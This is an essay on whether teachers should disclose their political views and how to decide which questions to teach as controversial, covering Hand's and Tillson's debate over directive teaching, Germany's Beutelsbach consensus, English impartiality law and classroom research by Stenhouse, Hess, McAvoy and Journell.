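# Teachers' Political Disclosure, the Epistemic Criterion for Controversial Issues, and Their Application to AI

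## Why teachers' views on disputed questions are a problem

In the philosophy of education, *disclosure* means that a teacher shares a personal view on a disputed question with students, and *withholding* means not sharing it. Whether teachers should disclose their political views and which questions they should present as disputed are old problems in the ethics of teaching. They are also legal problems, since some countries limit what a teacher may promote in class. Both problems have recently come up again for AI assistants, which answer political and moral questions for millions of people.

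In the week after an election, a sixteen-year-old in a secondary-school course on how government and elections work might ask how the teacher voted. The question is fair and relevant to the course. The teacher can name a candidate, decline to answer, or turn the question back to the class. People have objected to all three responses, and their objections start from the kind of influence a teacher has.

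### Where a teacher's influence comes from

*When to teach for belief* (Tillson, 2017) begins with teachers' power to influence what their pupils believe. Much of this power is what Tillson calls perceived intellectual authority, which means that students take the teacher to be a reliable source on the topics of the lesson. They are usually right to do so, and schooling could hardly work otherwise. Students can check some of what a teacher tells them, but they can seldom do without trust altogether.

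Trust earned on one topic spreads to others. Knowing how officials count votes and how a bill becomes law does not make the government teacher a better judge than the students' parents of which candidate deserved to win. But a student who has found the teacher right about procedure all year cannot easily tell where the teacher's expertise ends. People can also be wholly mistaken about someone's authority, as in Tillson's extreme example of a cult leader whose followers believe everything they hear.

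Grading adds a different kind of pressure. A student who knows how the teacher voted and has to write an essay on that party's tax policy has a reason to slant it toward the teacher's views. This is true even if the teacher grades fairly, as long as the student suspects otherwise.

Children are also legally required to attend school and can rarely change teachers, whereas an adult who dislikes a newspaper's politics can stop buying it. In a state school, the public pays the teacher's salary, so a teacher who campaigns in class is paid partly by people who voted the other way.

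The British government warns in its guidance for England, *Political impartiality in schools* (2022), that some pupils are too young to tell a contested view from a fact. A teacher may promote a partisan view to them without meaning to, and even a balanced lesson may not seem balanced to them. Sixteen-year-olds are better able to tell the difference, but many have not yet heard the rival positions argued at length.

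These sources of influence do not always occur together. A university lecturer has authority and sets grades, but the students are adults who chose the course. A school librarian does not grade students. The government teacher has all of these sources of influence, so an honest "I voted for her" can influence students as a recommendation would, even when the teacher means only to answer a question.

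Critics also object to teachers withholding their views. A teacher who expects students to defend their opinions aloud but refuses to do the same can look evasive, or can suggest that decent people do not discuss politics. A teacher who never names a candidate can also still favour one side, by praising its arguments more warmly or choosing weaker texts for the other. *Covert steering* means moving students towards one's own view in this way without disclosing it. Students may find it harder to resist than a frank statement, because they do not know there is a bias to discount.

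### Two questions that come apart

The sixteen-year-old is asking about disclosure, which is whether the teacher may state a personal view. Whether the teacher should present the matter as open or settled in the lesson is a separate question. The two are easy to confuse if we assume that a teacher who states a view is thereby teaching it. The examples below show that a teacher can combine the answers in any way.

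| | Teacher discloses a view | Teacher withholds a view |
|---|---|---|
| **Question taught as open** | After a class debate on lowering the voting age, the teacher says which side they favour and why, without trying to win the class over. | The teacher runs the same debate and, when a student asks, declines to take a side. |
| **Question taught as settled** | The teacher explains that human emissions are warming the climate, adds that the evidence convinced them personally, and marks the contrary answer wrong. | The teacher has the class work through temperature and emissions records until the conclusion is plain, and never mentions a personal belief. |

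The voting-age teacher who shares a view still leaves the question open. Tillson argues that this is because "I believe this" is mainly a report about the speaker and only indirectly a claim about the world, and it puts less pressure on the listener than a flat assertion does. The climate teacher is guiding students towards a fixed conclusion even without stating a view. Tillson compares this guidance to school experiments, where the teacher takes a wrong result as a sign that the class botched the procedure, not that it made a discovery.

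The table's row labels come from the philosopher Michael Hand. *Directive teaching* means teaching a claim to persuade students that it is true or that it is false. A biology teacher who wants students to believe that vaccines do not cause autism is teaching directively. *Nondirective teaching* means teaching a claim so that students understand it and the reasons for and against it, without trying to persuade them either way. For example, a politics teacher might spend three weeks on socialism and test whether students can state its main arguments and the replies to them, without wanting them to become socialists or anti-socialists.

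Nondirective teaching has its own aims. According to Tillson, a teacher may promote understanding of a political theory, and interest in whether it is true, without promoting belief or disbelief in it. Hand's definitions depend on what the teacher intends, and critics dispute whether intention is enough without some account of behaviour.

Disclosure and withholding concern only the teacher's own belief. A teacher who answers "I voted for the Greens, mostly because of their transport policy" is disclosing, while one who answers "I don't tell classes how I vote, but let's look at why people chose each party" is withholding.

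*Indoctrination* is a more serious charge than any of these. It means imparting beliefs in such a way that students hold them without regard to evidence and argument. A teacher who has a class chant every morning that the ruling party is always right, and punishes anyone who asks why, is indoctrinating. So is a teacher who drills the theory of evolution in the same way and shames a pupil for asking about the fossils. The theory is true, but indoctrination depends on how students come to hold a belief. Directive teaching therefore need not be indoctrination, since the biology teacher can persuade the class about vaccines by going through the studies.

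According to Hand (2025), in *Does indoctrination still matter?*, educational theorists have treated indoctrination as a distinctive vice of teaching for at least half a century. Some now doubt this view because they think indoctrination is impossible, unavoidable or in some cases desirable. Others accept the danger but deny that it is peculiar to teaching. Hand rejects all of these objections and defends the traditional view. This defence has limited bearing on the government teacher, because telling one student about one vote is not indoctrination on any ordinary understanding of the word. Objections to it need another ground, such as pressure or unfairness.

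### Germany's Beutelsbach consensus

Educators and legislators had to act before philosophers agreed. In West Germany, rival schools of civic education had fought bitterly over the purpose of political teaching, and in 1976 their representatives met in Beutelsbach to restart discussion between them. The meeting produced a minimum standard known as the Beutelsbach consensus. It is not a statute, but funding bodies enforce it, mainly by making adherence a condition of funding, and German civic educators still treat it as the core of their professional ethics.

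The Beutelsbach Consensus has three principles. The best known is the *Überwältigungsverbot*, the ban on overwhelming pupils. *Der Beutelsbacher Konsens im Wortlaut* states that teachers may not catch pupils off guard, by whatever means, for the sake of desirable opinions, and so hinder them from forming an independent judgement. It places the boundary between political education and indoctrination here. The second principle is that whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics must also appear as controversial in the classroom. The third is that pupils should be able to analyse a political situation, work out how it affects their own interests, and look for ways to influence it. For example, a pupil from a renting family whose city is voting on a rent cap should leave school able to work out what the cap would mean at home and whom to write to about it, while which way to vote remains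 the pupil's own decision.

On the sixteen-year-old's question, the consensus treats the teacher's personal standpoint as relatively uninteresting once opposing opinions get a proper hearing. It gives more weight to viewpoints missing from the lesson, and raises the question of whether teachers should introduce positions foreign to the pupils' social and political background. In a class where every family votes the same way, this could mean that the teacher argues for the missing side.

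German practice since then has not moved towards requiring teachers to stay silent either. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2021), a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, joined five foundations linked to other parties in a statement on the neutrality that the constitution and the states' school laws require. They interpret this neutrality as allowing teachers to make political remarks, as long as the remarks are not one-sided advertising for a party. They also say that teachers have a duty to oppose anti-democratic statements.

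### The law in England

In England, sections 406 and 407 of the *Education Act 1996*, which also apply in Wales, place duties on the local authority, governing body and head teacher of each maintained school (one funded through its local authority). Section 406 requires them to forbid both partisan political activities by pupils under twelve and "the promotion of partisan political views" in the teaching of any subject. Section 407 requires them to take reasonably practicable steps to ensure that pupils who meet political issues at school get "a balanced presentation of opposing views". Regulations made in 2014 put matching duties on independent schools and on academies, which are state schools outside local authority control.

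Section 406 is headed "Political indoctrination", but it covers much more than indoctrination in the philosophers' sense. A teacher who hoped to convince the class that income tax should be higher, and who argued for it honestly, with good evidence and time for replies, would not be indoctrinating anyone. The head teacher would still have to stop this teaching because it would promote a partisan view. In effect, the statute forbids directive teaching on partisan political questions, however well the teacher does it.

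The High Court considered the meaning of these sections in 2007, after the government had sent Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth* to schools. The government did not dispute that the film presented political views. The New Law Journal reported that the parties disagreed about what "partisan" meant and what the duty of balance required. Mr Justice Burton took "one-sided" to be the best synonym for "partisan", and held that balance requires a "fair and dispassionate" approach. Under the current guidance, which follows the ruling, schools need not give every view equal time or find an opposite for each one, and teachers may critically examine the views they present.

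*Political impartiality in schools* does not impose a blanket ban on teachers sharing their personal opinions. The government reasons, much as Tillson does, that pupils generally respect and trust their teachers, which gives a teacher's opinion extra weight. As a general principle, teachers should therefore avoid expressing personal political views to pupils unless they are confident that this will not amount to promoting them. A teacher who does share a view should not present it as fact and should note that there are opposing views. The government teacher, if employed in England, may therefore say how they voted, but should generally avoid doing so. Before an election, the same teacher may test the claims in the parties' manifestos against economic research and correct pupils' factual mistakes, provided the lesson does not lead everyone to a single conclusion.

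These rules are a subject of party politics. In early October 2026 the Conservative education spokesperson, Laura Trott, complained of issues "laced with political bias" in classrooms and proposed tougher impartiality rules with mandatory training (Tes, *Tories plan teacher impartiality training amid ‘brainwashing’ fears*, 2026). Later that month the Labour government accepted all 27 main recommendations of Sir David Bell's review of antisemitism in schools and colleges. The recommendations include materials to help staff discuss controversial issues, especially the Israel-Palestine conflict (Jaffa, *Schools need new teaching tools to cover Israel-Palestine conflict*, 2026). The government also intends to strengthen its impartiality guidance (Tes, *Antisemitism review*, 2026).

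### The test behind the rules

Teachers in Germany must present controversial questions as controversial, and schools in England must ensure balance on political issues. Before either rule can be applied, someone must decide which questions it covers, and most of the difficulty lies in that decision.

The English guidance gives examples of what counts as a political issue. The scientific facts of climate change do not, and schools need not present unsubstantiated denials of them, but the choice of remedies may well be political. Teachers should be clear that racism is unacceptable, but must stay balanced on whether to withdraw funding from the police. The government bases its position on climate science on the evidence, and its position on racism on principles it believes British society shares. In other cases it uses disagreement as the test. An issue is clearly political if the main parties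 differ over it, and may be political even if they agree, as long as the public still debates it and "different legitimate views are expressed". Applying this test requires deciding which views are legitimate, but the guidance does not define the term.

The grounds can also conflict. If a large party began to campaign on the claim that emissions do not warm the climate, the question would become politically contested even though the evidence had not changed. The English guidance follows the evidence on this point but gives no general rule. It leaves the classification to teachers' "reasonable judgement" and advises them not to promote a view when in doubt. This default protects schools from complaints of bias, but it also makes a nervous teacher more likely to present a question as open when the evidence has settled it.

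The German wording has the same gap, since "controversial in scholarship and politics" does not cover a question that divides politicians but not researchers. Siegfried Schiele, who co-edited the volume from the Beutelsbach conference, later conceded that it is not easy to decide how wide the range of controversies should be. Philosophers have proposed several tests for which questions to treat as controversial. The best known is the *epistemic criterion*, under which a teacher should treat a question as controversial only when people can hold contrary views on it without those views being contrary to reason.

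## When sharing a view becomes teaching it as true

A teacher who follows the epistemic criterion does not try to persuade students of an answer to an open question, but may still mention a personal view. Such a teacher needs to know when mentioning a view becomes persuading. Philosophers disagree about when this happens, and about whether it depends on the teacher's state of mind or on the teacher's behaviour.

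In *Afterwords* (2014), a two-page reply to critics, Hand distinguished directive from nondirective teaching only by intention. The directive teacher intends to persuade, while the nondirective teacher intends not to. In 2008, when he defended the epistemic criterion at length, he instead described directive teaching as teaching a question as settled, along with its answer, and identified it by the teacher's willingness "to endorse one view on a matter as the right one".

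The two wordings can give different results. Suppose a teacher says after a class debate that sixteen-year-olds should have the vote, and explains why. This looks directive on the 2008 wording, because the teacher has endorsed one side. It is nondirective on the 2014 wording, provided the teacher is not trying to persuade the class. Tillson thinks the earlier wording may have misled some critics into defending a teacher's right to disclose views on unsettled questions, a right Hand says he never opposed. Tillson suspects that Hand was expressing the same idea more clearly in 2014, since the 2008 article also mentioned the aim of having students share the teacher's view.

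There is good reason to define directive teaching by its aim. Hand's *Moral education in the community of inquiry* (2020) distinguishes it from *didactic* teaching, which means teaching by telling. A lecturer who spends an hour explaining what socialists believe and how their opponents reply is teaching didactically, but may not want to convert anyone. A maths teacher who guides pupils through the steps of a problem may never tell them the answer, but knows what it is and means them to reach it. Judging by how much a teacher tells the class would put both teachers in the wrong category.

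### Two teachers who do the same thing

Tillson asks whether two teachers could act in the same way and yet only one teach permissibly, just because their intentions differ. Suppose both give the same speech about the voting age, in the same tone, to similar classes, but only one hopes to persuade the students. If that is the only difference, he argues, the epistemic criterion is "pedagogically idle", because it neither requires nor rules out anything a teacher might do in a lesson.

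Tillson accepts that intentions matter when we judge people. Someone who is cruel to be kind differs morally from someone who is cruel for its own sake, even if they do the same thing. He also thinks we can often tell what people intend. But he objects that a teacher with the right intention still needs to know which actions serve it.

The charge of idleness is a little too strong, since a teacher who has resolved not to persuade will usually plan the lesson differently, for instance by looking for better readings on the side they reject. But people often act in ways that do not serve their intentions. A government teacher might sincerely want to leave an election open, but smile at every criticism of one candidate and ask for evidence only when students criticise the other. By the end of term, half the class might have drifted towards the teacher's favourite. On Hand's definition, this would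 still be nondirective teaching, because the teacher never meant to persuade anyone. Tillson replies that a teacher can do wrong by promoting a view negligently, and a test of intention alone cannot detect this.

Hand has a partial answer, because he defines indoctrination differently from directive teaching. The philosopher John White has long defined indoctrination by the teacher's intention, most recently the intention to prevent reflection on a belief. In *Moral education and indoctrination*, Hand (2018) instead defines it by its result in the student, and he thinks that teaching which prevents people from thinking for themselves is wrong "whether that is intended or not". If the government teacher's smiles have left students with a preference that no argument can shift, Hand can condemn the teaching despite the teacher's good intentions.

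This answer does not cover every case of negligent influence. Students often adopt a view because they trust the person who seems to hold it. In a 2003 article that Tillson quotes, Hand said that successful teaching for belief in claims not known to be true is indoctrination, except where students perceive the teacher as an intellectual authority on those claims. If a student wrongly believes the government teacher is an authority on candidates and adopts the teacher's preference for that reason, the case seems to fall under this exception, and the teacher would have neither taught directively nor indoctrinated. Hand was writing about religion, and he thought that pupils past the earliest years know their teachers cannot vouch for religious claims. It is less clear that sixteen-year-olds know their teachers cannot vouch for political claims, particularly when the teacher's subject is government.

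Judging teachers by results also makes blame depend on luck, since a careless teacher might face an unusually stubborn class and change nobody's mind. Tillson therefore considers the outcomes a teacher risks as well as those the teacher intends. To assess the risk, we have to look at what the teacher does.

### Marks, nods and raised eyebrows

Marking is the most visible way a teacher can teach a view as true. Tillson suggests that the debate about directive teaching could become a debate about which answers a teacher may mark right or wrong. A teacher may mark "2 + 2 = 5" and "the sun goes around the earth" as wrong, but not "blue is nicer than pink". Taking marks off students who oppose votes at sixteen would penalise them for disagreeing with the teacher.

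Universities use a similar standard. *Freedom in the Classroom*, a statement by the American Association of University Professors, says an astronomer may insist that students accept that the earth orbits the sun, unless the students have good astronomical grounds to disagree. The association calls this instruction, not indoctrination. It cites the philosopher John Dewey, who thought teachers abused their freedom when they taught untested opinions as truth.

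An examiner can mark a student's understanding of a view without judging the view itself. For example, an examiner who takes marks off an essay for claiming that socialists want to abolish trade unions is correcting a mistake about socialism, which is compatible with nondirective teaching. The marking would become directive if the examiner took marks off an accurate essay because it concluded in favour of socialism.

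Tillson also says that asserting a claim, nodding at it and marking it correct all fit an attempt to impart it, while denying it, shaking one's head and marking it incorrect do not. A teacher can instead do none of these. He adds that when a topic has a right answer, a teacher may be less willing to move on while the class remains unconvinced. A maths teacher would be uneasy about moving on while the class still believed 2 + 2 = 5. A teacher who is just as uneasy about leaving a class divided over the voting age has probably started to teach one side as true.

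Much of a teacher's influence is less deliberate than this. Tillson uses the term *micro-directivity* for the barely noticeable remarks and gestures teachers make to move a lesson along. A teacher might say "that's right" to end a discussion, nod at one student and raise a sceptical eyebrow at another, or challenge one comment and let the next pass. Using words such as "certainly" or leaving out a qualification can have the same effect. For example, a teacher might flatly assert that "Jesus died for our sins" instead of saying "Catholics, like me, believe that Jesus died for our sins," which makes clear whose belief it is.

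A pattern of responses is better evidence that a teacher favors one side than a single nod, which may mean only that the student has put a point well. A colleague observing the class could count how often the teacher asked each side for evidence, without having to guess at the teacher's motives. Teachers may need this kind of outside help. In *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020), Sowey and Lockrobin point out that teachers usually work without peers who might correct them, and cite research suggesting that cognitively sophisticated people are, if anything, worse at detecting their own biases.

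Tillson concedes that a general list of permitted and forbidden acts may be impossible because so much depends on context. Institutions still write rules about conduct. One American school district, East Union, bars teachers from advocating partisan causes "through any classroom or school device" but lets them express a personal opinion. Whether they may do so depends on what they encourage students to do, and students must be able to voice their own opinions without damaging their relationship with the teacher. A head teacher could check both conditions by watching a lesson.

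### Three ways of stating a belief

The wording of a disclosure also affects the kind of pressure it puts on the listener. Tillson compares three sentences that all disclose and endorse the teacher's view: "Jesus is the son of God", "we believe that Jesus Christ is the son of God" (where "we" includes the children in the class), and "I believe that Jesus Christ is the son of God".

"Jesus is the son of God" is an assertion about the world, and Tillson says it places an onus on listeners to accept the speaker's testimony. A student who doubts it has to doubt the teacher's word. "We believe that Jesus is the son of God" describes what the students believe, and since some of them may not believe it, the sentence works as a prescription. If the teacher says "I believe" instead, a student can accept this as a true report about the teacher and still disagree about Jesus.

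"We believe" may sometimes put more pressure on students than a flat assertion, even though the assertion sounds stronger. A student who rejects "sixteen-year-olds should have the vote" disagrees with a teacher, but one who rejects "in this class we believe that sixteen-year-olds should have the vote" is also placed outside the group, which can matter more at that age than being wrong. "I believe" is the mildest of the three, though students may still worry about their grades, and a teacher who repeats it every week is doing more than answering a question.

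Heavy qualification can also mislead students. Tillson mentions that Andrew Wright, a writer on religious education, worries that students who keep hearing beliefs attributed to particular groups may conclude that Christianity is "true for" some people and Islam "true for" others. They would then treat a question about the world as a question about identity. A teacher can guard against this by adding that Christians and Muslims cannot both be right about whether Jesus was the son of God.

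### Steering a discussion

A teacher can also lead students to a conclusion without stating any belief. Hand calls this *steering*, which means guiding participants towards a predetermined conclusion "by means of strategic prompts, questions, and interjections". *Framing Classroom Discussion of Same‐Sex Marriage* (Hand, 2013) treats whether to steer a discussion as a separate choice from how to frame it. A teacher who frames a lesson around whether same-sex and opposite-sex relationships are similarly valuable must still decide whether to guide the class to an answer.

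Hand defends steering even in a *community of inquiry*, where many teachers reject it. In this method of teaching philosophy, associated with Matthew Lipman, pupils investigate a question together by testing one another's reasons, and the teacher facilitates. Lipman and his co-authors condemned manipulating the discussion so that children adopt the teacher's personal convictions. Hand agrees about convictions that are open to reasonable dispute. But he thinks there are decisive reasons for basic moral standards, such as the prohibition on stealing, and that the teacher should make sure the class hears those reasons. If no pupil raises the best argument, the teacher can introduce it. He thinks pupils can still inquire properly, because inquiry requires only that the answer be hard to find and that they do not yet know it.

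Sowey and Lockrobin, who run philosophy sessions in schools, accept that a teacher may make sure the class hears the strongest arguments, but not that the teacher should guide the class to a conclusion. They argue that even when a teacher gives good reasons and students come to agree, the students may have deferred to the teacher's status or wanted to please, rather than been persuaded by the reasons. Sowey and Lockrobin have seen teachers run what they call "pseudo-inquiries", in which anything goes as long as the class eventually endorses the teacher's conclusion. Students who expect this may start to doubt that any discussion is really open.

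Sowey and Lockrobin illustrate the problem with a filmed history lesson at an American high school. The class was discussing a former slave who took his master's horse when he left the plantation. One student thought this was stealing, but justified. Another saw the horse as pay for thirty years of unpaid work. The teacher, Avram Barlowe, set out the disagreement and asked the class who was right. Sowey and Lockrobin argue that a teacher who steered the class towards "do not steal" would have forced students to say either that the man did wrong or that he did not steal, which would have excluded the first student's view.

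This is a strong objection to clumsy steering, but Hand can avoid it. A teacher could guide the class to see why societies need a rule against stealing and then leave open whether the rule applied to the horse. The objection about status is harder to answer. A pupil steered to a solution in maths can check each step, but a pupil in a moral discussion cannot easily check which arguments the teacher left out. Sowey and Lockrobin also doubt that teachers can reliably tell justified standards from controversial ones. Hand replied in *Directing moral inquiry* (2020) that it is not unreasonable to expect this of teachers. His defence depends on teachers making the distinction correctly, because the same prompts and interjections would be covert steering in a discussion of the voting age.

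### Soft-directive teaching

Some philosophers would prefer what Warnick and Smith call *soft-directive teaching* in *The Controversy Over Controversies* (2014). The teacher says which position seems most reasonable, gives the reasons, and asks students to think carefully about why it might be wrong. For example, a teacher might argue for a voting age of sixteen and then ask the class to find the weakest step in the argument. Warnick and Smith think that defenders of the epistemic criterion have too narrow an idea of what learning to be rational involves, and that teachers need more options than persuasion and neutrality.

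Hand replied that there is no room for a new category because, as Tillson reports the argument, a teacher either intends to impart a belief or does not. Tillson notices that this doesn't fit Hand's own definition of nondirective teaching, which requires an intention *not* to persuade rather than just the lack of an intention to persuade. A teacher who says "I voted Green" while handing out worksheets, without thinking about the effect on the class, has neither intention and so falls outside both of Hand's categories.

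Hand could repair his definition by counting as nondirective every teacher who does not intend to persuade. Even then, his reply would not fully answer Warnick and Smith's proposal, which describes a manner of teaching. Teachers can speak in a soft-directive manner whether or not they aim to persuade, and their endorsements can be more or less forceful. Tillson thinks that in practice the method comes close to nondirective teaching with disclosure, since the teacher does not mark students right or wrong. He worries that this changes if the teacher's advocacy is sustained and takes over the course. He also notes that Warnick and Smith's model sentence begins by stating what "we believe".

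Tillson's main worry is that teachers will present every claim in the same manner. Palaeontologists know that dinosaurs existed. Many also believe that an asteroid strike killed them, but Tillson thinks the evidence justifies this belief without making it irrational to disagree. A teacher who introduced both claims as the most reasonable position, open to challenge, would give students the same degree of confidence in each, which Tillson calls absurd. The same problem arises if a teacher gives the truth of Christianity the same standing as the fact that the Christian Bible contains four gospels.

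Warnick and Smith's teacher could reduce the problem by varying how strongly they endorse a view, but students would have to notice the difference. Tillson wants a clear demarcation between sharing a view and teaching it as true. One sign that a teacher is teaching a view as true is that they use it as a premise. A teacher can build a lesson on the fact that dinosaurs roamed the earth, but one who says "God loves you" and builds on that is treating a disputed claim as already agreed, however gently they say it.

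Tillson concludes that teachers do wrong when, whatever they intend, they act in ways suited to imparting a belief that others can reasonably reject. They also do wrong when they fail to act in such ways for a claim that nobody can reasonably reject. He still wants teachers to admit that even the best-supported claims could be mistaken. But a biology teacher who says "personally, I'm persuaded that vaccines don't cause autism, but make up your own minds" presents an established result as a private opinion, and a student could reasonably conclude that scientists are still divided.

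## Should teachers tell students their political views?

A government teacher can tell students about their own vote, and the reasons for it, without trying to persuade them, and so without teaching directively. Scholars of civic education have disagreed since the 1960s about whether teachers should do even that.

### Kelly's four stances

Many of these scholars use a classification by Thomas Kelly, an American education researcher. In *Discussing Controversial Issues* (1986), Kelly distinguished four stances a teacher can take.

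| Stance | Disputed questions in lessons | The teacher's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive neutrality | The teacher leaves them out. | It never comes up. |
| Exclusive partiality | The teacher leads the class to one answer. | The teacher presents it as correct and tries to win students over. |
| Neutral impartiality | The class discusses them, and each side gets a fair hearing. | The teacher keeps it private. |
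| Committed impartiality | The class discusses them, and each side gets a fair hearing. | The teacher states it and invites students to challenge it. |

Kelly preferred committed impartiality. Few people defend exclusive neutrality or exclusive partiality for a course on government. If a teacher avoids every disputed question, students get no practice in arguing about politics with people who disagree, and English law forbids teachers to campaign for a party in lessons. Most of the debate is therefore about neutral and committed impartiality, which differ only in whether teachers share their own views.

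An article from the EdCan Network, a Canadian education organisation, uses Kelly's work to distinguish neutrality, which is a personal stance, from impartiality, which is a discipline in teaching. A teacher who covertly steers a class is neutral but not impartial. Teachers who say they voted for a party may still run a very fair debate about that party.

### Stenhouse's neutral chairman

The classic argument for teachers withholding their views comes from England. In 1967 the Nuffield Foundation and the Schools Council, a national curriculum body, commissioned Lawrence Stenhouse to develop a humanities course for pupils aged 14 to 16. In his Humanities Curriculum Project, pupils discussed subjects such as war, poverty, the family and relations between the sexes. Thirty-six schools in England and Wales tested it between 1968 and 1970.

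In these discussions, the teacher acted as a "neutral chairman". According to *Safari Profiles* (MacDonald, 1975), the chairman expresses no views on the issue, but listens, summarises, controls interruptions, brings in new evidence and stops the group from agreeing too early. Pupils talk to one another rather than to the teacher. In a discussion of whether a country should ever go to war, the chairman might hand round a soldier's letter and a pacifist's speech and ask how each writer would answer the other.

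MacDonald, who directed the project's evaluation, lists its five premises: adolescents should discuss controversial issues in class; teachers should accept that part of their job is not to promote their own views; the core of the work should be discussion rather than instruction; the discussion should protect differences of opinion rather than aim for consensus; and teachers should remain responsible for the quality and standards of their pupils' learning.

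Rudduck (1988), in *Changing the World of the Classroom by Understanding It*, explains why her close colleague Stenhouse wanted teachers to keep their views to themselves. Teachers disagree with one another about controversial issues, and parents may disagree with them too, but the traditional authority of the role could give any one teacher's view undue weight in a discussion. Pupils also need to learn to judge for themselves by weighing evidence and looking at a question from different angles. Stenhouse therefore made the teacher responsible for the process of inquiry and left its outcome to the pupils.

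He meant this neutrality as a procedure. A chairman may have strong convictions and need not think that all opinions are equally good, so the academics who accused the project of ethical relativism misunderstood it. According to MacDonald, critics on the left called the project "bourgeois indoctrination", critics on the right called it a "dangerous revolution", and the Schools Council suppressed the project's collection of materials on race.

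Results in the case studies ranged from very poor to excellent. Schools were much more authoritarian than they realised, and teachers had to persist before the method worked. Tests suggested that pupils with trained teachers gained in language skills and self-esteem, though MacDonald calls the testing programme "seriously flawed in execution". Six schools used the materials on race in an experiment designed mainly to check an earlier conclusion that teaching about race increases prejudice. The evaluators could not confirm that conclusion. Bagley reports in *Teaching About Race Relations* that there were moderate but statistically significant shifts towards tolerance when specially trained teachers used the neutral-chairman approach.

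Pupils' views can shift in the same direction even when their teacher takes no side. The evidence and the discussion may have persuaded them, as Stenhouse would have hoped. But the choice of materials may also have influenced them, since a teacher who chairs the discussion without ever giving an opinion still decides which document to hand out next.

### Arguments for withholding

Teachers who keep their views private mostly do so because they fear influencing students. Hess and McAvoy, in *Excerpts from The Political Classroom*, found two separate worries behind this fear. Students might adopt the teacher's view, or they might feel they have to pretend to share it, perhaps to get a better grade.

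The worry that students will adopt their teacher's views rests on Stenhouse's point about authority. McAvoy's *Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?* describes political views as beliefs and choices that people in a democracy may make for themselves. A teacher who says which candidate they support therefore gives that candidate an unearned advantage in a decision that belongs to the students.

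The size of this advantage depends on what else the students know. McAvoy doubts that a class that had studied gun laws for two weeks would drop its conclusions after hearing the teacher's. A sixteen-year-old who asks about an election the class never studied has much less knowledge to weigh against the teacher's answer.

Students can pretend to agree with a teacher without changing their minds, so evidence that they keep their opinions would not answer the worry about pretence. Teachers can reduce the pressure to pretend by giving high marks to good essays that disagree with them. But students writing the first essay of the year have only the teacher's word that disagreement is safe.

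Keeping quiet does not fully protect students either, because they guess their teacher's politics. Journell (2016), in *Making a Case for Teacher Political Disclosure*, quotes Meira Levinson, who taught in overwhelmingly Democratic schools in Atlanta and Boston and did not tell students her politics. Many of her students assumed she was a Republican, she thinks because they associated Republicans with wealthy white people. *I Didn't Want to Trigger Them*, based on interviews with seven Latinx high-school students in three American states, also found that students infer a teacher's politics without being told. A student who guesses wrongly may slant an essay towards a view the teacher does not hold.

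Teachers also have reason to withhold their political views for the sake of students' families. McAvoy argues that because schooling is compulsory, the state should not use it to win children over to a party. Her example is Ms Vakil, a teacher who walks into school in October 2016 wearing a Hillary Clinton badge and takes off her coat before teaching. Students who support Donald Trump may feel unwelcome in her class. But she also shows students what a politically active adult looks like, and teachers keep some of their rights as citizens while at school.

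McAvoy thinks the answer depends partly on the other teachers. If they wear different badges and the school encourages reasoned discussion, students will see Ms Vakil's badge as one opinion among many. If they all wear the same badge, the school itself appears to be taking a side. This is a good reply to the claim that any disclosure makes a school partisan, but it helps least in schools where most teachers and families vote the same way.

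Parents may also think that a teacher who shares a political view is trying to persuade students. In an interview published by GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, Diana Hess said that teachers can have good ethical reasons to share their views, but she worried that in a polarised period the public would misread this as an attempt to change children's beliefs. A teacher who shares their views fairly can therefore still lose a family's trust.

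### Arguments for disclosure

The simplest argument for disclosure is honesty. Some teachers in Hess and McAvoy's research thought it more respectful to reveal a bias than to try to hide it. A teacher who claims to have no political opinions is usually lying. But a teacher who says "I have a view, and I'd rather not share it" deceives nobody. Teachers can therefore honestly withhold their views, as long as they don't pretend to have none.

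Journell, who trains teachers, thinks disclosure is also valuable as an example. Students rarely see tolerant political argument on television or online, and may not see it at home. A teacher shows them how to argue this way by defending an opinion, taking objections seriously and treating opponents with respect. Students who disagree with the teacher get practice in challenging someone with authority over them, and those who agree see someone on their own side being fair to the other.

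A teacher could model much of this without disclosing anything, such as by arguing each side of a question. But students would not see how someone gets from conflicting considerations to a decision, which may be the hardest part to learn. The example a teacher sets by disclosing also depends on circumstances the teacher does not control. Miller-Lane, Denton and May (2006), in *Social Studies Teachers’ Views on Committed Impartiality and Discussion*, interviewed twelve teachers in a rural American county about Kelly's proposal. Most preferred to remain impartial facilitators, and one of their two main reasons was that nobody could guarantee the tolerant environment committed impartiality requires. Journell himself admits that the line between committed impartiality and exclusive partiality is thin, and that teachers move back and forth across it depending on the issue.

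His most distinctive argument is that disclosure makes a teacher's bias visible to students. Teachers who try to be neutral still reveal their politics, but many students do not notice and may take the teacher's opinion as fact. If the teacher discloses, students can discount the slant, as an informed viewer does with Fox News or MSNBC.

Some evidence suggests that teachers who try to be neutral are less neutral than they think. During the 2008 presidential election, Journell observed four teachers who refused to say whom they supported. All four regularly made value judgements about parties or candidates, and one often showed Barack Obama's speeches without any Republican reply. McAvoy gives a similar example of an economics teacher, Ms Wishner, who says during a lecture that all the indicators show the economy improved under Obama and that anyone who says otherwise is ignorant. Most indicators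 did improve from the low point of the recession, but wages for the lowest-paid 40 per cent stayed flat and inequality kept rising. Hess and McAvoy call such asides "political seepage". McAvoy cites research by Nancy and Richard Niemi which found that teachers typically do not remember making these remarks and believe they never share their views.

Students are also poor at spotting a teacher's slant. After the 2012 election, Journell asked 26 honours students how their officially neutral teacher had voted. The teacher had privately told Journell that he was voting for Obama, and had shown this preference in class all term. Eleven students named Obama and could point to something the teacher had said. Another eight named Obama but either couldn't say why or guessed from facts such as his being middle-class. Four thought he had voted for the Republican, Mitt Romney, and three had no idea.

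Disclosure would not necessarily have helped the fifteen who had missed the signs. A student cannot work out which of Ms Wishner's statements to distrust just from knowing that she is a Democrat. The student might reject her true claim that unemployment fell along with her doubtful claim that every indicator improved. A student who knows little about economics cannot correct for her slant even after learning of it.

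Journell's evidence that students discount their teachers' political views comes from two other classrooms in 2008. Mr Ryan, a conservative, told his mostly pro-Obama class whom he supported and gave their opinions equal weight. Mr Leander supported Obama loudly and called Republicans "narrow-minded" and even "evil", but he never penalised students who disagreed. Surveys before and after showed no shift towards either teacher's politics. But two classes are a very small sample, and one conservative student said Mr Leander had made him "more of a Republican". If he moved right because of the insults, he was still reacting to the teacher rather than to the arguments.

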